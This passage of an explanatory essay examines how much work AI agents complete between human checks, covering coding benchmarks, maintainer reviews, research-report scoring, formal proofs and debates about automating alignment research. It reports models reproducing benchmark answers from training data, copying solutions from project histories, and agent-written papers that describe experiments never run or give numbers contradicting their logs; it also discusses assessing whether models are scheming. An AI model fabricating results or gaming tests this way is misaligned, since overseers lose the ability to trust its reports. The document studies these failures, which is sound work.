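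Frequent inspection helped a good deal on the issues that the agent had failed alone. The agent resolved 24% of them with an inspection every 3 steps, but only 14% with one every 15. On the issues it had resolved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval tested, and inspecting every 3 steps instead of every 15 mostly increased the amount of text processed by about half.

These inspections are automated, so they do not shorten the unit, and they use computing instead of a person's attention. More frequent inspections also gave the agent more advice from the stronger model, which may explain part of the benefit. But a human supervisor would face the same difficulty, because the best interval depends on whether the run is going well, which nobody knows at the start.

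Wang and colleagues therefore let the interval change during the run. If an inspection finds the agent on track or making only small mistakes, the system waits longer before the next one. If an inspection finds a serious problem, the system discards the proposed step and returns to the shortest interval. With this system, the agent resolved 76 more of the 300 issues than it did alone, and a second coding agent resolved 47 more.

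A programmer could supervise the shop's agent in much the same way. She would review single fixes at first, move to whole features after a run of good results, and return to single fixes after a serious error. She would need to lengthen the units slowly, because a short run of successes is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that gets a quarter of its fixes wrong will get ten in a row right about 6% of the time.

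## The unit task of a code agent

Programmers already divide their work into named pieces, which makes it easier to see how large an agent's unit is. The table lists six pieces that someone could give to a code agent, in order of size. A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as calculating the balance left on a gift card. A patch is a set of changes to existing code. A pull request is a patch that its author submits to a project, asking the maintainers (the people in charge of the code) to merge it into the main copy.

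| Piece of work | Who looks next | When it counts as finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A completed line | The programmer who is typing | She accepts the suggestion |
| A function | The programmer who asked for it | It gives the right output for each input |
| A patch for one reported issue | A reviewer, often a maintainer | The problem is gone and everything else still works |
| A merged pull request | Whoever next runs or changes that code | A maintainer has merged it |
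| A feature | The person who asked for it | Customers can use it |
| A whole program | Its users | It does the job they wanted it for |

A merged pull request often contains more than one unit, because a maintainer checks each version of the patch before merging it. If she asks for changes twice and then accepts, the agent has completed three units: the first version and two revisions. If she accepts the first version, the patch is a single unit. A feature or a whole program can also be a single unit, but reviewing every patch along the way divides it into smaller ones.

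### Why the usual unit was the patch

From about 2023 to early 2026, the usual unit task for code agents was probably writing a patch to resolve one reported issue. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, so the evidence is circumstantial.

An issue is a convenient unit task for a code agent. The bug report already serves as the instruction. Finding the cause, changing the code and running the tests are hard to split between workers, and a partial fix is no use. Nothing irreversible happens while the patch waits for review, and people were already reviewing patches in software projects long before AI agents existed.

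Bug fixing accounted for a third of Claude Code sessions in October 2025, according to Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions.

In interactive use, though, the unit was often smaller than a patch. A typical session in that study had about four prompts, and the developers in *SWE-chat* corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after nearly half of their prompts. At those rates, a bug fix that takes a whole session consists of two or three units. The unit was the whole patch when a programmer gave the agent an issue and came back once it had finished.

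AI developers also scored their agents on issues of this size, mostly with the SWE-bench family of benchmarks.

### Inside a SWE-bench item

SWE-bench appeared in 2023. It has 2,294 items from 12 open-source projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each item is based on an issue that the project's own programmers have since resolved.

One item comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Its login code wasted time by querying the database even when the username was missing. The human fix added two lines that make the login function stop immediately if the username or password is missing.

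An agent attempting this item gets the project's code as it stood just before the fix, along with the text of the issue. It doesn't see the human fix or the tests that will grade its patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests:

- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. For the Django item, such a test might check that a login attempt with no username causes no database query.
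- Other tests already pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards. They might check that people with the right password can still log in.

There is no partial credit, and no person reads the patch.

SWE-bench Verified, the version that most developers reported, has 500 items. OpenAI selected them in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 of the originals, with three engineers on each, to remove vague issues and unfair tests. The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compare those estimates with the size of the human fixes:

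| Estimated time | Share of items | Average lines changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 items | not given |

The estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though the engineers may not have known the code.

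About 87% of the items are bug fixes and 9% are feature requests. Brand and Denain trace this to the requirement that each item come from a merged pull request that also changed the project's tests, since such pull requests are mostly small, isolated repairs. Nearly half of the items come from Django. A high score therefore shows that an agent can make small, clearly described fixes in well-known Python projects.

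### Would a maintainer merge it?

In SWE-bench, a patch is finished when the tests pass, but in a real project it is finished when a maintainer agrees to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers agree to merge patches that pass the tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. They worked in GitHub, as they would for a real review, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

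Maintainers can disagree about a good patch, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being ready, which suggests that many of the rejections were over finishing touches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

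After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the hidden tests, compared with about 35 points without it. Even allowing for the noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest figure reflects the standards of the one maintainer who reviewed those patches.

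The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons:

- Core functionality: the patch did not resolve the issue, or had bugs of its own.
- Breakage: it resolved the issue but damaged other code.
- Code quality: it was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Some patches passed every test and still didn't work, so the gap isn't only a matter of taste. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. Later Anthropic models improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker.

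METR also converted both pass rates into time horizons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because few items take a person more than an hour, but the difference is large.

The study's most important limitation is that the agents couldn't revise their patches in response to comments, as human contributors usually do. Most of the human patches had probably been revised this way before the projects merged them. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

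METR lists other limits. The study covered one benchmark and one harness, and newer models might do better. The maintainers didn't have the automated tools they normally use in a review. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the adjusted gap look too large. On the other hand, METR told them not to penalise patches that lacked new tests, which favoured the agents. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but it disappeared when only the best model at each date was included.

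METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and smaller study, found an even wider gap on larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, and the human patches changed an average of over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time.

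METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation and one had a functional fault. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four ready, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. A patch can therefore fail as a finished unit and still save someone a good deal of work. Four patches are little more than anecdotal evidence, though, and the two projects have stricter standards than most.

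### Three endpoints for one patch

A code agent's work can be measured at three endpoints, each with its own success rate: when the agent submits the work, when the work passes the tests, and when it is ready to merge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results from 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but solved the task only 44% of the time.

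All three success rates could describe the same agent on the same issues. The right one for the shop to use depends on what happens to the patch next. If patches are deployed as soon as they pass the tests, half of them may have faults a maintainer would have objected to. If a programmer reads each patch first, the useful figure is the share she accepts. If she plans her week around the benchmark score, she will expect too many patches to be ready on first review.

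Letting the agent revise its patch would probably narrow the gap METR found. But each revision after a maintainer's comments is a new unit, and the maintainer has to read the patch again. An agent that gets 90% of its patches merged after three rounds of comments needs far more supervision than one that gets 90% merged on the first attempt.

### The benchmarks that followed

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

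OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about a sixth of the benchmark. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior not described in the issue. One issue described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

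METR's study seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, since the maintainers found that the tests had failed a valid patch in only one of 27 issues. But neither sample was random, and OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. The same benchmark can contain some tests that fail good patches and others that pass patches no maintainer would want.

OpenAI's other reason was that the models' training data included the answers, because the projects' code and fixes are public. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some items. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one item when given only its identification number. In another case, GPT-5.2 worked out what a hidden test would require by recalling the release notes of a later version of Django.

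OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic items. The items come from changes to features in public and private projects, and the agent's patch must pass new tests for the feature without breaking anything else. On the 731 public items, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's items were broken. Many had the same faults as before, but some had tests so weak that an incomplete feature could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding models copying solutions from the projects'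 records of past changes.

OpenAI's explanation is that an open-source issue and its pull request often come out of a long discussion between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the final code and the tests don't always match. The original work included several human checks, and the benchmark turns it into a single unchecked unit. This is probably a bigger problem for features than for small bug fixes, because people have more to discuss. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark items from scratch.

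### Have agents outgrown the patch?

The best agents of late 2026 can complete larger units than a patch. They reportedly succeed about half of the time on tasks that would take a person a working week. In September 2026, a Claude research model finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days of work. The proof has 13 million lines of code and about 30,000 smaller theorems, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. People gave the agents only occasional high-level guidance, so the whole proof may have been one unit.

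What people usually delegate has changed less dramatically. Anthropic's session study sorted Claude Code sessions by their main purpose:

| Purpose | Share of sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Fixing code | 26% |
| Writing new code | 25% |
| Running and configuring software | 17% |
| Planning, or understanding existing code | 14% |
| Data analysis and documents | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

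The share spent on fixing fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, while the shares spent on running software, analysing data and writing documents all grew. The estimated value of an average session, based on what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. The value of a typical fixing session rose by about 32%, so the repairs people gave agents were probably larger or harder than before.

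Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made most of both kinds of decisions, and about 8 in sessions where users did. Neither figure is evidence that people routinely handed over whole features.

The study leaves out sessions that ran without a user present, which are a substantial share of Claude Code's use and probably include the longest units. Its data also end in April 2026, before the newest models were released. A Claude model classified the sessions, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone went on to use the code.

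Delegating more work at once doesn't necessarily make the unit larger. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to get 16 pull requests, each fixing faults in a piece of Anthropic's software. If the fixes were independent of each other, these were 16 patch-sized units, like the shop's batch of customer emails.

Agents can now do much more than a patch between human checks, but the patch is probably still the usual unit wherever people review code before merging it. The unit stays small in those teams because a person can read only so much code, and agents don't make the reading easier. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the human fixes. They also point out that when the agent writes the tests, someone has to check those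 too.

### Proofs instead of code review

A machine-checked proof can remove the need to read the code. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or never do. For the gift-card feature, it might be that no series of purchases can total more than the card's value. The agent then writes a proof, in a language such as Lean or Rocq, that the code meets the specification, and a separate program checks every step.

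Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs for a checker. It doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent must try again. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The checker can catch every invalid step because it only has to confirm that each step follows from the last, whereas ordinary tests try only some of the possible inputs.

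Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

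The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash, but cannot try every possible input. Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications and then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not crash under stated conditions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the project, adds that Rocq checked the proofs, and that Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. Ordinary tests had missed one bug, in an image decoder, probably because it appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

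The proof checker is an automated check, so it doesn't end the unit. A person makes the human check by reading the specification and seeing that the proof passed, without having to read the code or the proof. The proof in this project was about 750,000 lines long for each entry point. The agent can write ten times as much proof without giving her more to read, so a longer unit saves review time here.

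She does have to read the specification carefully, because a proof covers only what the specification states. The gift-card proof would still hold if the shop emailed every card to the wrong customer. The proofs in the Anthropic project apply only to single-threaded programs (which do one thing at a time) for one type of processor, running in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They also don't address the maintainers' complaints about code quality, since badly organised code can still meet a specification.

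Specifications can be hard to read, too. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the proofs were easier to produce than the definitions and theorem statements that people had to audit. Claude's definitions worked, but the team spent most of its time revising them until a person could follow them.

The reviewer also needs to be sure that the specification describes the software that will run. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype for proving which AI model produced a reply, exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code. The team doesn't promise that the three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), so someone has to compare them by hand. The project with Theorem avoided part of this problem by proving properties of the compiled code, the instructions the processor carries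 out.

Just reading 239 specifications is a sizeable job. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a way to reduce this work for translations from Rocq into Lean. A program derives the specification for each translation from the original text, and the company used it on all 1,276 statements in a textbook. A person could then review the program instead of each specification, but a mistake in the program could affect every translation.

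## The unit task of a research agent

In April 2026 Google launched Deep Research Max, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* describes the kind of use Google intends, where the agent works overnight and analysts find a finished report in the morning. If nobody checks the work before then, the unit is the whole report. Users can also read and change the agent's search plan before it starts. If they do, the plan is one unit and the report is another.

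A success rate is harder to define for such a unit. Suppose the gift-card shop asks a research agent to find out, for each country where it sells cards, whether it may let them expire. The agent returns a single report with 40 claims, and all are right except one about Spain. A bug fix with one fault would fail its tests, but most of this report is still good.

The pieces of research that someone could give to an agent differ in this respect:

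| Piece of work | What makes it right | Can it be partly right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A retrieved fact | It matches the source | No |
| A supported claim | The source backs it up, and it is true | Hardly |
| An answered question | The answer is correct | Hardly |
| A cited report | Its claims are right and nothing important is missing | Yes |
| An experiment | Someone can rerun it and reach the same conclusion | Yes |
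| A proof | Every step follows, and it proves the intended statement | No |
| A paper | Its results are real, complete and worth knowing | Yes |

Whether a task is atomic doesn't depend on its size. A proof with millions of lines can be atomic because one false step can invalidate it, whereas a three-page report can still be useful despite several errors.

The report falls somewhere between the gift-card feature and the batch of customer emails. It looks like many units, because the claims about Spain don't depend on the claims about Japan, and half a report is of some use. But if the report ends by recommending one expiry date for every country, that recommendation depends on the claims about all of them.

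### Questions with one answer

The simplest benchmarks avoid this problem by asking for a single short answer. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions of this kind. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote them to have answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, and confirmed that the models of the time could not solve them. A question might give several indirect clues to a short-lived television series and ask for its name. The agent searches the web and answers, and a second model compares its answer with the correct one, as *AgentFugue* (2026) describes.

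GAIA, an older set of questions for general-purpose assistants, also has one correct answer per question, but an ordinary program grades it by comparing text, rather than a second model. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) counts a run on either benchmark as a success if the answer matches the reference, allowing for aliases and differences in formatting. The unit is the question, and each fact the agent retrieves is part of a step. An agent can therefore misread pages during its research and still pass if its final answer is correct.

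The best agents now answer more than nine BrowseComp questions in ten:

| System | BrowseComp score |
| --- | --- |
| Ten Claude Opus 5 agents, pre-release configuration | 93.6% |
| Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, one agent | 90.8% |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The others come from Steel.dev, which compiles published results. The ten agents still complete one unit per question, because together they submit one answer. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra no longer include GAIA.

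Differences of a point or two between BrowseComp scores mean little. Anthropic reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Google reported a lower figure, a gap The Decoder attributes to different test conditions. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs, where an agent could find them. Anthropic searched its multi-agent runs for leaked answers and counted those it found as wrong.

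DeepSearchQA's tasks are a step closer to writing a report. Each of the 900 tasks asks for a complete list, and the F1 score combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed. An agent that finds nine of ten items and adds no wrong ones gets a good score, 0.95, but its list is no use to someone who needed the tenth item.

### Scoring a whole report

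Designers of benchmarks for reports have to decide what to count. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench as 100 expert-designed tasks in 22 fields. The benchmark's two graders use different units.

One grader is a model that compares the whole report with a reference report on qualities such as coverage, depth of analysis and how well it follows the instructions.

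*FS-Researcher* (2026) describes how the other grader checks a report claim by claim. A model extracts each statement together with the web page it cites and removes duplicates. It then reads the cited page and decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that the cited page supports, and a second metric is the average number of supported statements per report.

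A claim can pass this check and still be false. If the report accurately cites a page about Spanish gift cards, but the page went out of date last year, the claim is wrong. *DREAM* (2026) separates citation faithfulness from factual correctness.

Neither property covers what a report leaves out. To check for omissions, most designers use a rubric, a list of things a good report should contain. *DRBench Pro* (2026) notes that designers draw these lists from sources such as expert reports, Wikipedia or model-generated criteria. DeepResearch Bench II, a successor to the first benchmark, has 9,430 small criteria based on articles by experts, and people spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, according to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). A report meets a criterion only if it contains the required fact or inference, and any number has to match. This finds omissions well, but it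 probably catches few of the false statements that an agent adds, since the experts couldn't list those in advance.

A rubric score also depends heavily on the grader. In DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real users' questions, a model marks each criterion as met or unmet. Anthropic says that changing the judging model can move a system's score by 10 to 25 points, although the systems stay in the same order. In some earlier tests, the grader scored complete reports as empty because the agent had left out the tags marking the start and end of the report. So these scores are useful for ranking systems, but a score of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of a report is right.

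Developers can also choose which unit to report. LongCat-DeepResearch ran all 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks in September 2026, and its developers published the scores for whole reports but not the citation accuracy.

### Forty claims at 98%

Suppose each of the 40 claims in the shop's report has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The full distribution is:

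| Wrong claims in the report | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45% |
| One | 36% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three or more | 5% |

The agent is 98% reliable if the unit is a claim and 45% reliable if the unit is a whole report that must be free of errors. To deliver an error-free report 90% of the time, the agent would have to get about 99.7% of its claims right.

Errors in a report are often linked, because several claims may come from the same source. Suppose the 40 claims come from ten sources, four from each, and the agent misreads 2% of sources, getting all four claims wrong each time. Each claim is still right 98% of the time, but the chance of an error-free report rises to about 82%. But a report with errors has at least four, and they probably agree with each other, which makes them harder to notice.

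Most readers don't need all 40 claims. If the shop sells mainly in Spain and only five claims bear on its decision there, the chance that all five are right is about 90%. The relevant unit is then the conclusion and the claims it depends on.

The claim is the better unit when the reader will use the claims one at a time and can check each one before using it. A lawyer who takes three rules from the report and looks up each before quoting it loses little if a fourth is wrong, though she has checked only those three.

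The report is the better unit when someone will rely on all of it, for example if the shop copies the 40 rules into its checkout software. It is also better when the conclusion depends on most of the claims, or when an omission would matter. If the report omits one country's ban on expiry dates, checking every claim in it won't reveal the omission.

A spot check can easily miss an error. If one of a report's 40 claims is wrong and the reader opens five citations, she has a one in eight chance of picking the bad one. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing reports, allows the judging model to request one outside fact-check per criterion, and the model's instructions include the warning that such a check "does not certify the whole report". Checking all 40 claims at three minutes each would take two hours. That might be worthwhile for the checkout software, but it would use up much of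 the time the agent saved.

### Experiments and papers

An experiment leaves behind something a grader can run, so the grader doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of the result. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a model marks the work against a detailed rubric. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), the best system scored about 34%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored about 29%. A single round of grading for all 20 papers cost around $832.

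UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers other sciences, including chemistry, optics and robotics. Each of its 93 items is one key experiment from a published paper. The agent gets the paper, a description of what to reproduce and the specialised software, with a time limit of 4 to 72 hours. It must submit a program that runs the whole experiment.

The evaluators delete everything the agent's runs have produced, execute the program in a clean environment and score only the output of that new run. The median experiment has 38 criteria. Ordinary software checks properties such as units and numerical tolerances, while a model judges the points that need scientific interpretation. A convergence claim, for instance, earns credit only if the new run produces a record of the convergence. The grader can use the agent's report to find evidence but can't accept the report as a substitute for it.

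Agents often reproduced part of an experiment but rarely all of it. The highest average score among the ten agent configurations was 59%, but none fully reproduced more than 13 of the 93 experiments, with full reproduction defined as a score above 90%. All ten failed to fully reproduce the same 71 experiments. Agents often built and ran a reasonable simulation but then failed to show that it supported the paper's claim. A scientist who can finish the work herself may find a 59% reproduction useful, but anyone who needs to know whether the paper's claim holds needs the whole experiment.

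A new paper is a larger unit still, and there is no known result to compare it with. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also stated what a follow-up had to show for them to accept it, and the agents saw these conditions in advance.

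Nine agents each wrote all 15 papers, taking about 14 hours per paper on average. When an agent stopped, the software could restart it up to five times to review its own work. Each paper remained one unit because this check was automated. A grading model then assessed whether the work was honest and complete and whether it met the scientist's conditions.

None of the 135 papers passed on all three counts, and 114 failed on honesty. Most often, the failing papers described work the agent never did, gave numbers that contradicted its own logs, or didn't match the code. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents failed it every time. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers and might have been lenient towards its own, though none of those passed on all three counts either.

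The pass mark was strict, since one failed condition was enough to reject a paper. But a reader who sees only the finished paper can't tell an invented experiment from a real one. For now, the most research that someone can safely accept from an agent without reading its logs seems to be well short of a paper.

### Proofs

In mathematics the unit task can be much larger, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. Proofs in ordinary language still need a reader. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, three models marked its 24 solutions, and a solution counted as correct only if all three agreed. All 24 passed. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem and gave all six full marks. This is good evidence that those six school-level proofs are correct, but a panel of experts would take much longer to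 check a research proof of several hundred pages.

The Claude agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, far too long for any panel to review, but nobody has to read it because the proof checker has checked every line. Someone still has to read the statement that the proof establishes, which takes a few lines in a formal language. The statement is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

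Fermat's theorem already had a human proof from the 1990s. In September 2026, OpenAI published new results on an open problem, the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped to lower it to 186. (OpenAI's word is "helped", so people may have done some of the work or checked it along the way.)

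This result shows how a formal statement can go wrong. In a language such as Lean, the statement could be that for every number N there are two different primes, both larger than N and at most 186 apart. If the writer leaves out "larger than N", the primes 2 and 3 prove it. If the writer leaves out "different", any prime larger than N can be paired with itself. The checker would accept a valid proof of either version, even though both are trivial.

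So a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. She also has to read the definitions behind it, because a faulty definition, like a missing word, can make a difficult theorem trivial. Reading them is easy for whole numbers and harder for the more abstract objects of modern mathematics. She should also check that the proof doesn't assume anything it was supposed to prove. Lean helps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on.

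As with proofs about software, the amount of human checking doesn't grow with the length of the proof, whereas a longer report contains more to check. A proof checker can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving, so mathematicians still have to judge that themselves.

### Research that people judge badly

Much research has no equivalent of a proof checker, and in some of it human judgment may be unreliable too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), makes this argument. It calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with a proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. A bus is hard to define precisely, but anyone can see whether a photograph contains one. On others, people's judgment is systematically wrong. For example,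 nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, with little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

The paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. One proposal is to let agents do a growing share of it, so that each generation helps to assess whether the next is safe. The final product would be an estimate of how likely a new model is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

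One reason is that nobody can safely test a very capable system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results prove.

They also have to combine many results whose errors may be linked. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, each has a 20% chance of being misleading, and the overall verdict is wrong only if all ten are. If the papers are independent, the verdict has about a one in ten million chance of being wrong. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the verdict is wrong at least 5% of the time. A reviewer could read all ten papers carefully and find no mistake.

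Agents' errors may also be harder to find than human errors. Developers train models partly on human approval, which tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that few people would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

If this is right, extra human checks may add very little. Two reviewers who each catch 65% of errors will together catch about 88% if their misses are independent, but only 65% if they miss the same errors.

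Carlsmith took a more hopeful view a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some only has to improve a number, some is normal science that people can test by experiment or mathematics, and some is conceptual research that people can do little to evaluate except think about it. He argues that much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Agents could do much of this first, including experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual work. He also expects other industries to work hard on the same problem, because it will hold back automation in those industries too, though he worries that their solutions might come too late.

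Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that these kinds of research can be kept separate. An experiment that looks crisp involves many small judgments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did. Drawing an overall conclusion from a hundred such experiments is fuzzy even if each one is sound. This seems to be the main disagreement, and Carlsmith's plan depends on whether good experiments can improve people's judgment of the conceptual questions.

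Another possible answer is to define vague work more precisely before it starts, as Lee and colleagues did. They checked whether a paper was honest, complete and up to a standard a scientist had set beforehand, but not whether it was good science. This works if the scientist knows what to ask for. But for a safety assessment of a system more capable than any before it, nobody can be sure the list of conditions is complete.

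Another fair objection is that science has generally progressed despite poor judgment, because later work often exposes earlier errors, as when physicists eventually gave up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but they worry that a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, and that the harm might be irreversible. Their argument is therefore much weaker for research whose errors can be found and fixed before they do much harm. If the shop's report is wrong about Spain, a customer will probably complain, and the shop can extend the cards.

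Making the units smaller is the usual remedy for unreliable work, but it has limits here. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a fuzzy task would help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether that is true of alignment research. Someone would also have to recombine the parts, and linked errors make that difficult. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on finished research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. Because the right answers are known, researchers could measure how often people approve wrong ones.

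## The unit task of a customer-support agent

A customer writes to the gift-card shop because the checkout refused her card. The shop's support agent asks for the card number, finds that the shop deactivated the card by mistake, refunds her £40 and tells her so. A week later the money hasn't arrived, and she writes again.

The unit here could be one of the agent's replies, the refund, the conversation, or the customer's whole problem, which has taken two conversations so far. The conversation is usually the best choice. In most replies, the agent only asks for information or passes it on, and the replies depend heavily on each other. The refund matters more than any reply, but whether it is right depends on what the agent learned beforehand. The customer cares about the whole problem, but the agent's work on it stopped when the first conversation closed, so her second message starts a new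 unit.

The unit task is the whole conversation because nobody at the shop checks the agent's work before the case closes. If an employee reviewed every refund or draft reply first, the units would be smaller.

Some conversations contain more than one unit. For example, a customer might ask for a refund and a change of address, which are two independent jobs. Conversations also tend to fail the containment test, because a refund goes through before the conversation ends.

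### Does the customer check the work?

The customer reads every reply, so she can partly fill the role of the missing reviewer. Suppose the agent asks whether it should refund £40 to her Visa card. She can see the amount and the card, she can say no, and no money has moved yet. If she reads the question before agreeing, she meets all three conditions for a human check, but only for the details she can judge. She can't see the shop's records or its refund policy, so she can't tell whether the shop owes her £40 or £25. She also has little reason to object if the refund is too large.

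Her agreement is therefore a check on whether the agent understood her, but not on whether it followed the shop's rules. The shop needs the agent to do both, so for the shop the unit continues to the end of the conversation. A "thanks" from her after the refund has gone through is too late to count as a check on the refund.

### A benchmark made of conversations

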